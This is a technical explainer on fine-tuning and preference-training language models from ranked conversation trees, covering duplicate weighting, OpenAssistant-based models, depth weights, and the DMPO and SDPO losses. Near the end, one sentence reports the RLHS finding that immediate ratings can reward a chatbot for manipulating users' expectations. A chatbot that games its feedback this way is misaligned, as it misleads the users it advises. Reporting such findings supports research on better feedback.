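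Computing a shared prefix only once doesn't remove this duplication. The methods described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* and by Wang and colleagues are designed to give the same result as training on every thread separately, so A still counts three times.

### Three remedies

*Weighting by one over the count* multiplies A's loss by 1/3 in each of its threads, and B's and E's by 1/2, so every reply counts once in total. Masking a reply's loss after its first appearance gives the same totals. *HARTS* describes a reinforcement learning system that masks repeated replies this way and still gives later replies their full context.

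The weights have to apply to replies because weighting whole threads can't give the replies equal weight. Wang and colleagues show that if each thread has a weight, a token's weight is the sum of the weights of the threads that contain it. In the top-two example, A's weight therefore always equals the combined weight of E and F.

*Training only on the last reply* removes the duplicates, but with the five threads it also drops A, B and E, which are never last. The developer can avoid this by making eight examples, one ending at each reply. Each reply then counts once, as with the first remedy, but only if earlier assistant replies are masked. Without the mask, the eight examples would contain 16 reply-level losses, five of them on A.

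Eight examples repeat a lot of context, but the program doesn't have to process it each time. *CoT-Factory* (2026) computes a shared history once as a trunk, attaches the text to be learned as leaves, and applies the loss only to the leaves. The paper uses this layout to train a model that fills in missing reasoning in records of AI agents' work, but the layout would also suit a conversation tree.

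*Sampling one thread per tree* means choosing a random path each time the tree comes up. *OpenAssistant Dataset*, part of the documentation for the training framework Forgather, describes a random walk that favours replies with higher quality ratings. It turns the ratings into probabilities with a softmax, the exponential formula also used in the Plackett–Luce model. If A were rated 0.8 and B 0.4, a softmax with a temperature of 1 would choose A 60% of the time. A lower temperature would favour A more strongly.

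The table shows each reply's share of the total loss for the top-two example, assuming that all replies are the same length and the random walk is equally likely to pick each sibling.

| Method | A | B | E | F, J, K (each) | H, I (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full threads | 25% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| One over the count, or eight last-reply examples | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
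| Last reply of the five threads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| One random thread | 22% | 22% | 11% | 11% | 6% |

Sampling reduces repetition within a pass, but early replies still get more weight on average. It also limits the influence of large trees, since a tree with 30 replies supplies no more threads per pass than a tree with three. Counting each reply once gives all replies equal weight, so large trees dominate. That seems the better default when trees are of similar size, and sampling seems better when a few are much larger than the rest.

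### OpenAssistant's Falcon models

Kilcher and colleagues released two versions of Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters. They trained one only on top-ranked threads and the other on a mixture of OpenAssistant threads and other instruction data, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of ranking.

| Model | Average on language tests | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
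|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B before fine-tuning | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Top-ranked threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Mixture | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

*Elo* is a chess rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In the Vicuna test, the players are chatbots and a language model judges their answers. The 139-point gap means the top-ranked model should win about 69% of its comparisons with the mixture model. The mixture model did better on OpenAI Evals, a broad collection of tasks, and on the programming test HumanEval.

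Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of ranking because their training data differed in too many other ways. The mixture kept the top two replies at each point, which gave 29,899 OpenAssistant threads, about a third of its roughly 88,000 examples. The rest came from five other datasets, including one of programming tasks and one of grade-school maths, which may explain the higher HumanEval score.

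The OpenAssistant data also came from exports on different dates. OpenAssistant's model card, *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model*, gives an export date of 6 May 2023 for the top-ranked threads, while the mixture used an export from 2 June. The model trained on the top-ranked threads ran for 560 steps of 144 examples, or about 7.5 passes over the data, which implies roughly 10,750 threads.

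The top-ranked model also beat ChatGPT on the Elo test but scored far below it on the other two tests. Elo scores therefore probably depended more on good conversational style than on problem-solving ability. Kilcher and colleagues took the inconsistent rankings as a sign that either automatic evaluations are unsuitable or the models have different strengths.

### Guanaco

The best-known use of top-ranked OpenAssistant replies is Guanaco, a family of chat models introduced in *QLoRA*. *QLoRA* takes the top reply at every level of each tree, which yields 9,209 examples from a dataset of 161,443 messages. It then fine-tunes Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on these conversations without reinforcement learning.

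Human raters and GPT-4 compared the models' answers to the 80 Vicuna prompts. GPT-4 also judged answers to 953 user messages from OpenAssistant's validation set, with the earlier turns included. The resulting Elo ratings were:

| Model | Humans, 80 prompts | GPT-4, 80 prompts | GPT-4, 953 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
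| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

These were strong results for an open model in 2023, but Guanaco's lead over ChatGPT disappeared on the larger set of prompts, and human raters agreed only moderately with one another. Fine-tuning also did not add general knowledge, as Guanaco 65B scored 62.2% on MMLU, down from 63.4% for LLaMA before fine-tuning.

*QLoRA* also compared Guanaco 33B with OpenAssistant's LLaMA model of the same size, which was trained with RLHF on the same dataset. GPT-4 gave Guanaco 97.8% of ChatGPT's score and the OpenAssistant model 94.9%, each with an error margin of over four points. Imitating the top-ranked replies thus did about as well as RLHF with the rankings. But the paper has no version of Guanaco trained on lower-ranked replies, so we can't tell how much choosing the top-ranked ones contributed.

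### Later tests of selection by rank

Other developers adopted the same filter. In August 2023, OpenAssistant published its own export of the best threads, with 12,947 for training and 680 for validation. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used only 3,200 replies, all of them English, first-turn and ranked first. By contrast, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compares instruction datasets, lists 34,795 OpenAssistant examples, nearly four times as many as *QLoRA* used.

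None of these projects compared top-ranked threads with all threads from the same trees, and no later published test appears to have done so with an equal amount of training. Such a test would need to control for thread count and reply length, because top-ranked threads are fewer and their replies may be longer.

*PRIOR* (2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, has a suitable design. It compares demonstrations selected by length with demonstrations selected at random from the same pool. Both sets have the same number of demonstrations and assistant tokens, and both models train for 50 updates. For ranked trees, the top-ranked threads could be compared with one random path per tree, matched in the same way.

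### The best reply at each turn and the best conversation

Choosing the top reply at each turn is *greedy* because each choice is made without considering later turns. Although A ranks above B, the conversation through B and J may have helped the user more than the one through A, E and H.

Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, such as what a company's profit was, without giving a year. Reply A guesses the year and answers in full, while reply B asks which year the user means. A looks more helpful on its own, but if the guess is wrong, the user has to correct it and wait for another answer. In an example from *Learning to Clarify* (2024), a model fine-tuned on 50 conversations about data tables answers incorrectly because it makes a wrong assumption. The paper's method instead trains on pairs that contrast actions, such as asking a question and giving an answer.

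OpenAssistant reduced this risk by instructing volunteers to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and to rank replies by how well they followed its guidelines. Some risk remained because a volunteer ranking first-turn replies can't know what the user will say next. Choosing threads by how the conversation ended would address this, but it requires judging the whole conversation.

A top-ranked reply can also be poor, since its rank means only that its siblings were no better. OpenAssistant's ranking page let volunteers mark all the replies as factually incorrect, but one of them still ranked first. The project also collected separate quality ratings, which a developer can use to drop top-ranked replies of low quality. Forgather has a minimum-quality setting for this purpose.

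If a developer trains only on the last reply, the earlier ones don't need to be the best available. For example, when *HelpSteer2* generates assistant turns as context for a later reply, it aims for a coherent conversation rather than the best response each time.

### What imitation leaves out of the ranking

Training on A, E and H uses 3 of the 11 replies in the example tree and none of its 11 comparisons. If E and F are both polite and well organised but only E is correct, supervised fine-tuning on E reinforces politeness and organisation along with the correct content, whereas a pairwise loss depends on how the two replies differ.

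Keeping the top two replies adds variety but treats both as good examples. If A and B were the only targets for the prompt and had equal weight, a model that fitted them perfectly would write each one half the time. With the uncorrected duplicates, it would write A 60% of the time and B 40%, only because A is in three threads and B in two. If volunteers had continued B in more threads than A, the same rule would have favoured B.

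A developer can use the same tree for both SFT and DPO, as *DiscoverLLM* (2026) does with simulated users and automatic scores. At each turn, several assistants reply, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply. *DiscoverLLM* then uses the full conversations for SFT and the chosen and rejected replies at each turn for DPO. Since only chosen replies are continued, the main thread never stops early because a chosen reply has no continuation.

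*Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses the rankings within SFT to teach the model to judge replies. A model fine-tuned on the top-ranked replies assessed each OpenAssistant reply in writing and scored it out of five. The team kept the assessments whose scores ranked the replies in the same order as humans had, and added them to the training data. The lower-ranked replies then appear as material to evaluate, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

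## Weighting early and late turns

A conversation tree holds comparisons at several depths, so any rule for weighting its pairs also decides how much each depth counts. Few developers mention this choice, but all of them make it. In the example tree, three simple rules give very different results:

| Rule | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Weight of A > B | Weight of H > I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
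| Equal weight per pair | 55% | 36% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Equal weight per comparison set | 25% | 50% | 25% | 4% | 25% |
| Equal weight per depth | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6% | 33% |

Kilcher and colleagues trained OpenAssistant's reward models with InstructGPT's averaged loss, which in effect weights each set equally. REFUEL, a reinforcement learning method for dialogue, picks the turn to train on uniformly at random, which is closer to weighting each depth equally.

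The shape of the tree also affects how much weight each turn gets. A nine-message tree from OpenAssistant's late settings has one pair at the first turn and, if volunteers fill it evenly, two at the second. The second turn then gets two thirds of the weight, whether the developer counts pairs or comparison sets. When annotators continue only from the reply they chose, each conversation has one comparison set per turn, so each turn in a four-turn conversation gets a quarter of the conversation's weight if sets count equally.

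Supervised fine-tuning also weights turns by depth. If all replies are the same length, training on the single thread A–E–H gives each depth a third of the weight. Training on the five threads from the top two replies, with their duplicates left in, gives 42% to the first depth, 42% to the second and 17% to the third.

### Weights from a target distribution

A developer can instead start from the mix of turns that the model will face. Let $p_d$ be the share of training pairs at depth $d$, $q_d$ the share the developer wants, and $L_d$ the average loss at that depth. Multiplying the loss on each pair by $w_d = q_d / p_d$ gives

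$$
\sum_d p_d\, w_d\, L_d = \sum_d q_d\, L_d ,
$$

which is the average loss under the desired mix.

Chat logs are a natural source for $q_d$. Suppose four of ten logged conversations end after one assistant reply, two end after two replies, and four end after three. They contain ten first replies, six second replies and four third replies, so the target is 50%, 30% and 20%. For the example tree, the weights are 0.92, 0.83 and 2.2. These weights correct only for depth. If volunteers write different follow-ups from real users, the prefixes at each depth will still be unrepresentative.

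Unequal weights make the training signal noisier, because a few pairs have more influence. A common measure of the cost is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an average with the same variance:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.
$$

Weighting each set equally reduces the effective number of pairs from 11 to 6.4, and so does weighting each depth equally. The weights from the chat logs reduce it only to 9.6. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't. Most of the overlap is among the pairs from the ranking of A to D, and both equal-weight rules give those pairs less weight, so the real loss under these rules is probably smaller.

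Capping the weights is a simple compromise. Weighting each depth equally multiplies the loss on H > I by 3.7. With a cap of 2, depth 3 still gets 21% of the total, and the effective sample size rises to 9.1.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, none of these weights would change the result. The model could fit the preferences at every prefix separately, and multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. Depth weights matter because data is limited, training stops early, and improving the scores at one depth can worsen those at another.

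### Arguments for early and late turns

Every conversation has a first reply, so comparisons at depth 1 are plentiful and relevant to every user. An early reply also affects everything after it. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o find the faulty turn in simulated social conversations that had gone badly, such as negotiations. In 78% of cases, it chose one of the first two positions in the paper's numbering, which are probably the agent's first two replies.

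*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, cites Gooding and Grefenstette for the claim that early turns have an outsized effect on how people perceive a conversation, but its own turn weights don't consistently favour early turns. Its main setting gives the first two turns a weight of 0.10 each and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the others. In a ten-turn conversation, every turn gets 0.10. If the conversation ends after five turns, each of the last three gets 0.27.

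A poor start does not always decide how a conversation turns out either. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) analysed how features of a conversation combine to predict user satisfaction. In one of the strongest combinations, satisfaction was highest when a highly stable interaction followed a poor start. In another, it fell most when the user remained consistent but the model's replies became less relevant.

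The argument from consequences is also limited in a ranked tree. Volunteers ranked A only as an answer to the prompt, so giving A > B more weight doesn't teach the model anything about A's consequences.

The first argument for giving late turns more weight is that they are scarce in training data. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TurnWise* that open training data is mostly single-turn. To measure the consequences, they built conversations of up to eight user messages in which the last message also made sense alone. GPT-4.1 then compared a model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the last message alone. If the earlier turns made no difference, the multi-turn answer should win about half the time.

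The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 won only 35.0% of these comparisons after DPO on data without multi-turn conversations. Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data raised the figure to 41.2%, and a mixture of 20,000 raised it to 44.2%. Scores on single-turn tests barely changed. Reweighting only counts existing preference pairs more heavily, so it can't supply the variety that comes with 10,000 new conversations.

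Human ratings also suggest that late turns have more room for improvement. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), perceived quality declined over the conversation when a language model wrote the replies and rose slightly when people wrote them. Comparing replies at late turns also tests skills that an opening prompt can't, such as remembering a constraint from three messages earlier.

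Training on early turns doesn't necessarily improve later ones. Ma and colleagues took pairs of conversation segments and applied DPO only to the first reply that differed. The model learned to separate the good and bad versions of that reply, but the gap between good and bad replies in later turns hardly changed. This suggests that improving later turns requires training on them.

### Comparing whole branches

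Some faults only emerge over several turns. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character that ends every reply to a distressed user with a question. Each reply looks engaging on its own, but the conversation becomes mechanical. An annotator who sees the history may notice this, but can't penalise it by ranking the siblings if they all end with a question.

Zhang and colleagues compared automatic judges with three annotators who had held long conversations with five models. Their judge agreed with the annotators about which of two models had better interactive ability 83% of the time when it scored whole conversations, but only 20% of the time when it scored single turns.

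A loss can compare whole branches if someone has judged them. Suppose a person prefers the conversation through A, E and H to the one through B and J. An OpenAssistant tree has no such judgment, although PRISM-X participants ranked whole conversations in a similar way. The simplest loss adds up the changes in log-probability over each branch:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{branch}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \Delta(y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \Delta(y_t^l)\right]\right).
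$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of assistant turns in the preferred and rejected branches (3 and 2 in the example). The sums leave out the user's messages. Any turn weights now go inside $\sigma$, where they change how much each reply contributes to its branch's score. Unlike weights on whole pairs, they can change the result even with unlimited data.

DPO is simple because its normalising terms cancel, but they don't all cancel if we apply its formula to each reply separately. The terms for A and B still do, but those for E, H and J remain because their prefixes differ. Even if $Z$ were the same everywhere, the longer branch would have one extra $\beta \log Z$ term.

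One way around this is to treat the entire branch as a single action, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes for models that use tools. This leaves only one normalising term, which depends on the opening prompt and cancels. The drawback is that the model learns which branch won but not which steps made it win.

### DMPO's length correction and turn weights

Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) changes the derivation instead. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for models that carry out tasks over many steps.

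Ordinary DPO limits how far the model's choice of reply can move from the reference model at each prefix. DMPO instead applies the limit to the model's *occupancy measure* $d^\pi(x,y)$, the frequency with which a model $\pi$ reaches prefix $x$ and then gives reply $y$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later turns count less.

The derivation has four steps:

1. With this limit, the reward of a reply becomes $\beta \log \big(d^{\pi^*}(x,y)/d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x,y)\big) + \beta \log Z$, and $Z$ is the same for every prefix.
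2. The reward of a branch is the discounted sum of its replies' rewards, with factors $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, three turns contain 2.71 copies of $\beta \log Z$ and two turns contain 1.9, so 0.81 copies remain after subtraction.
3. Dividing each branch's sum by the total of its discount factors leaves exactly one copy in each branch. The copies now cancel. This is DMPO's *length normalisation*.
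4. The chance of reaching H includes the chances of writing A and E first. The change in A's log-probability therefore appears in the terms for A, E and H, while the change in H's appears only once. The probabilities of the user's messages are the same under both models and cancel.

Collecting the terms gives

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \phi(t,T_w)\,\Delta(y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \phi(t,T_l)\,\Delta(y_t^l)\right]\right),
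$$

$$
\phi(t,T) = \gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t+1}}{1-\gamma^{T}}.
$$

For a branch of three turns, the weights are:

| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ close to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Even with almost no discount, the third turn gets only a third of the first turn's weight. Most of the extra weight on early turns at $\gamma = 0.9$ therefore comes from the occupancy measure, not the discount. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first reply counts and the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

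The derivation is approximate. Every prefix contains the replies before it, so there are some occupancy measures that no language model can produce, and the ideal one may be among them. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as a good approximation and say that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the goal in multi-turn settings.

### DMPO's results

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The preferred branches were expert demonstrations. The rejected ones came from a fine-tuned model and, in the *noisy* setting, included repeated actions and meaningless words. The table gives average rewards in that setting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

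| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average gain was only 0.006. Tuning its extra setting, $\gamma$, could account for some of that gain.

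In the *clean* setting, Shi and colleagues removed the noisy branches and compared DMPO with ETO, an earlier method that repeatedly collects new attempts and trains on them with a DPO loss. DMPO scored 0.701 against ETO's 0.698 on WebShop, 0.724 against 0.685 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and 0.617 against 0.611 on new ones.

In experiments on WebShop, a small $\gamma$ worked best when the rejected branches were noisy, and a larger one worked best when they were clean. On ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as the noisy rejected branches got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. Both results fit the explanation that DMPO reduces the influence of meaningless steps late in a failed attempt. This matters less for a human-ranked tree, provided that volunteers have filtered out spam and ranked the replies at every depth.

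### SDPO's objection and its equal-length segments

Ma and colleagues argue that DMPO's derivation counts the discount twice, because the occupancy measure already contains $\gamma$, and that it does not prove that dividing by length is valid.

The first objection seems weak because the discount inside the occupancy measure is the same for both models, so it cancels from their ratio and is applied only once in the final loss. The second is stronger because dividing by length replaces a branch's total reward with a weighted average, which changes the assumption about how people judge conversations.

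They also criticise comparisons of complete conversations. A failed conversation may contain many good replies, and the loss makes all of them less likely. If the better conversation started from scratch, it may have gone well because the other speaker behaved differently.

Their alternative, segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO), compares only the part of the conversation around a mistake:

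1. GPT-4o finds a faulty turn in a conversation with a low score for achieving the agent's goal.
2. The agent restarts from just before that turn and produces five new continuations. The best one is kept only if it scores higher than the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the segment of the better continuation that made the difference, starting at the first reply that differs.
4. The software takes a segment of the same length from the original conversation and computes the plain branch loss on the two segments.

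Both segments have the same number of turns, so a constant $Z$ cancels without any division. The closest equivalent in the example tree would be to compare A–E with B–J, which share the opening prompt and have two assistant turns each.

However, the equal turn weights in SDPO's loss don't follow from its derivation. Ma and colleagues start from the same occupancy measure as DMPO, in which the first reply also affects the terms for every later reply. Substituting this measure into their preference model without a discount or a length correction gives three turns weights of 3, 2 and 1, but their loss gives each turn a weight of 1.

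### SDPO's results

Ma and colleagues collected 1,019 pairs of segments and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. They tested it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o scores how well an agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10 and the effect on the relationship from −5 to 5. Every method in the table started from the same model, which had first been trained to imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo.

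| Training | Goal, talking to itself | Relationship, talking to itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o | Relationship, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

SDPO also did best with Mistral as the starting model. The figures come from one test run per method, though Ma and colleagues found the scores stable. GPT-4o both chose the segments and judged the results, which may have favoured SDPO. Three reviewers checked 40 pairs by hand and, on average, considered GPT-4o's choice of faulty turn wrong in only two and ambiguous in about 11.

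They then varied the segment lengths. The goal scores below are for the agent talking to itself:

| Length of rejected segment | Length of preferred segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Same | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

The lengths are all odd, and each segment starts and ends with the agent speaking. The lengths probably include both speakers' messages, so a segment of length 3 would contain two agent replies.

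Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results with unequal lengths to the uncancelled $Z$. The collapses, which occurred only when the rejected segment was longer, could have another explanation. The model can always lower the plain loss by making rejected text less likely, and a longer rejected segment gives it more text to make less likely. Comparing the complete remainders of the two conversations still gave a respectable 8.19, although they usually differ in length.

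Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to longer stretches of role play. Two models each continue the same conversation for ten turns with a simulated user, and an automatic judge picks the better continuation. The two continuations become a training pair in which every turn has equal weight, and the winner is added to the shared prefix for the next round. For agents that operate phones, *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps branches of different lengths. It fills the gaps with placeholders, reduces the placeholders' influence on the loss, and gives more weight to the steps that matter most to the user's privacy preferences.

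### Whether unequal length is the real problem

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a different derivation that gives equal turn weights without requiring equal lengths. It assumes one reward $u$ for the whole conversation. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward from prefix $x$ if the best model continues from there, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Then $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$.

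The normalising term at one turn is then part of the value that the previous reply was aiming for. When we add up the turns, most of these terms cancel in succession:

$$
u = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t) + V(x_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[V(x_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(x_{t+1})\Big].
$$

$V(x_1)$ depends only on the opening prompt, so it cancels when two branches are compared. The last sum measures luck by comparing the value after the user's actual message with the average value over all the messages the user might have sent.

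Xiong and colleagues work on maths problems in which the model writes code and reads the output. The code determines the output with no randomness, so the plain branch loss is correct. Their proof assumes a fixed number of turns, but they note that a shorter solution can be treated as one that stopped early. With repeated rounds of training on this kind of loss, Gemma-1.1-it-7B improved from 46.1% to 51.2% on the MATH benchmark.

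Real users are less predictable. Suppose reply B asks which year the user means. The user may answer clearly, leading to a situation worth 0.9, or lose patience, leading to one worth 0.3. If both are equally likely, the average is 0.6, so a branch with the clear answer scores 0.3 above average by luck. Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is biased in such conversations. Equal-length segments don't remove this bias, and a tree with only one follow-up per reply gives no way to measure it.

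### Evidence on turn weights in dialogue

The SOTOPIA experiment includes a fairly direct test of turn weights. Ma and colleagues trained ETO and DMPO on the same pairs of conversations, but ETO's loss weights every turn equally while DMPO's favours early turns. The two methods' scores in the table differ by at most 0.05, and by at most 0.04 with Mistral. SDPO's larger gain came with different training pairs, so choosing which turns to compare may matter more than weighting them.

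Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of turn weights alone in *DiaTool-DPO*, using dialogues where an assistant must ask for missing information, call a tool or decline the request. They trained on automatically generated pairs of good and bad conversations. Adding weights that decrease from turn to turn to an otherwise plain loss left the score for declining requests at 0.870 and lowered the score for asking questions from 0.806 to 0.778. The scores for asking questions are all multiples of 1/36, so that drop is probably one answer.

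Jung and colleagues use DMPO's formula without the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, so a small $\gamma$ gives nearly equal weights. For three turns, the weights are 1, 0.99 and 0.90 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1, 0.70 and 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Performance did not differ significantly across this range.

They suggest that their benchmark hides the benefit because it tests each turn with a correct history, so an early mistake can't affect later turns. That may partly explain the result, but the weights also made little difference in SOTOPIA, where agents hold complete conversations.

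A second adjustment, dividing the weights by their sum, seemed to matter more. DMPO's weights add up to more for longer branches (1.93 for three turns and 1.47 for two at $\gamma = 0.9$). In Jung and colleagues' data, the better conversation was always longer when the assistant needed to ask for information, which made those pairs look too easy. Dividing by the sum and requiring a margin between the branches raised the score for asking questions from 0.778 to 0.917, while the margin alone left it at 0.778. These results also come from single runs.

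### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied depth weights on a human-ranked tree while keeping everything else the same. In a simple experiment, a developer would train several reward models on the same pairs, with the same starting model and number of updates, and change only the weights. One model each could use equal weight per pair, equal weight per set, equal weight per depth, more weight on early turns and more weight on late turns. The average weight should be the same for every model, so that none trains with larger updates overall.

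A further version should shuffle the weights randomly among the pairs. This would keep the effective sample size the same but remove the link between weight and depth, separating the effect of favouring certain turns from the effect of noisier training.

The developer should report accuracy on held-out trees separately for each depth, because an overall average would depend on the choice of depth weights. Repeating the comparison with DPO would show whether the weights also change what a model writes. In that test, people should hold complete conversations with the models so that early mistakes can affect later turns.

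Late OpenAssistant trees are too shallow for a thorough test. Anthropic's helpfulness data would be more suitable because its conversations are longer, although few of them continue from a rejected reply.

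## Whether comparing sibling replies isolates one turn's contribution

Any scheme for weighting turns assumes that comparisons at a given depth measure something about that turn. Sibling replies suit this purpose because they share a prefix. E, F and G all follow the same prompt, reply A and user follow-up, so nothing earlier in the conversation can explain why an annotator put E first. If an annotator prefers E to J, however, the reason might be only that A had put the conversation on a better course.

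A comparison set is like an experiment that holds the conversation history fixed and changes only the reply. What it measures depends on what the annotator sees and judges.

### Immediate judgement, continuation value and average effect

A reply's contribution can mean at least three things. The *immediate judgement* is how good the reply looks to someone who has read the prefix and the reply but nothing later. The *continuation value* is the average final score of the conversation after the reply, under a stated way of continuing. If $R$ is the score of the finished conversation and $\pi$ is the model that writes the remaining replies, the continuation value of reply $y$ after prefix $x$ is

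$$
Q^\pi(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x,\, y,\ \text{then } \pi \text{ and the user continue to the end}\big].
$$

The *average effect* compares two ways of replying, $f$ and $g$, over a whole distribution $d$ of histories:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[Q^\pi(x, g(x)) - Q^\pi(x, f(x))\big].
$$

In the earlier example of the unclear question about a company's profit, reply A guesses the year and reply B asks for it. Suppose annotators prefer A in their immediate judgement, but 50% of conversations succeed after A and 60% after B. B's continuation value is then 0.1 higher than A's.

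Suppose that only 30% of requests are ambiguous in this way, and that asking a question lowers the success rate by 0.05 in the other 70%. The average effect of asking is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.05, or −0.005. Asking is the better choice in this conversation, but asking on every request would slightly lower the overall success rate.

An OpenAssistant ranking measures only the immediate judgement, because volunteers ranked each reply as an answer to the last message. A volunteer could imagine how the conversation would continue, but the rank would then reflect a forecast of the continuation value, not the value itself.

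Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that such forecasts are difficult because a reply's value can depend on what both speakers do later. A seller's high opening price, for example, may look like a mistake but turn out to be part of a good strategy.

*RLHS* (2025) addresses this problem for chatbots that give shopping advice. After a real or simulated user acts on the advice, a model simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchased item meets the user's needs. The evaluator gives feedback only after this simulation. According to the paper, immediate ratings can reward a chatbot for manipulating users' expectations.

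People might also judge a reply by what it makes possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contrasts two accounts of how people compare stretches of behaviour. Under *partial return*, they add up the rewards within each stretch. Under *regret*, they judge how far each stretch falls short of the best result possible from its starting point. The two accounts agree if both stretches start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Sibling replies start from the same state, but they rarely end the conversation and users are unpredictable, so the two accounts may rank them differently.

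If annotators judged by regret, sibling rankings would reflect continuation value. The regret of a reply is $V^*(x) - Q^*(x,y)$, where $V^*(x)$ is the best achievable average from the prefix and $Q^*(x,y)$ is the continuation value if the best possible model takes over. Siblings have the same $V^*(x)$, so only $Q^*$ affects their order. We can't tell from the ranks alone which account is right. OpenAssistant instructed annotators to favour the reply that best satisfies the user's request, which seems closer to an immediate judgement.

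### An arbitrary constant for each prefix

Even perfect sibling rankings would not put replies from different points of the tree on a common scale. To prove this, take a reward function $r$ that fits the comparisons, choose any function $c(x)$ of the prefix, and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two siblings,

$$
r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).
$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ fit every sibling pair equally well. The same holds for whole rankings under Plackett–Luce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the pairwise result as a proposition and notes that the loss can't show whether a reply is good in absolute terms.

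Adding a constant at each prefix is the only change to $r$ that preserves the preference probabilities between siblings. If $r$ and $r'$ give the same probabilities for all siblings at a prefix, they also give the same score differences, because $\sigma$ is one-to-one. Rearranging gives $r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2)$, so $r'$ and $r$ differ by the same amount for every reply at that prefix. The example tree has 11 scores and 4 prefixes with ranked replies, so its rankings can determine at most 7 independent differences and leave 4 constants undetermined.

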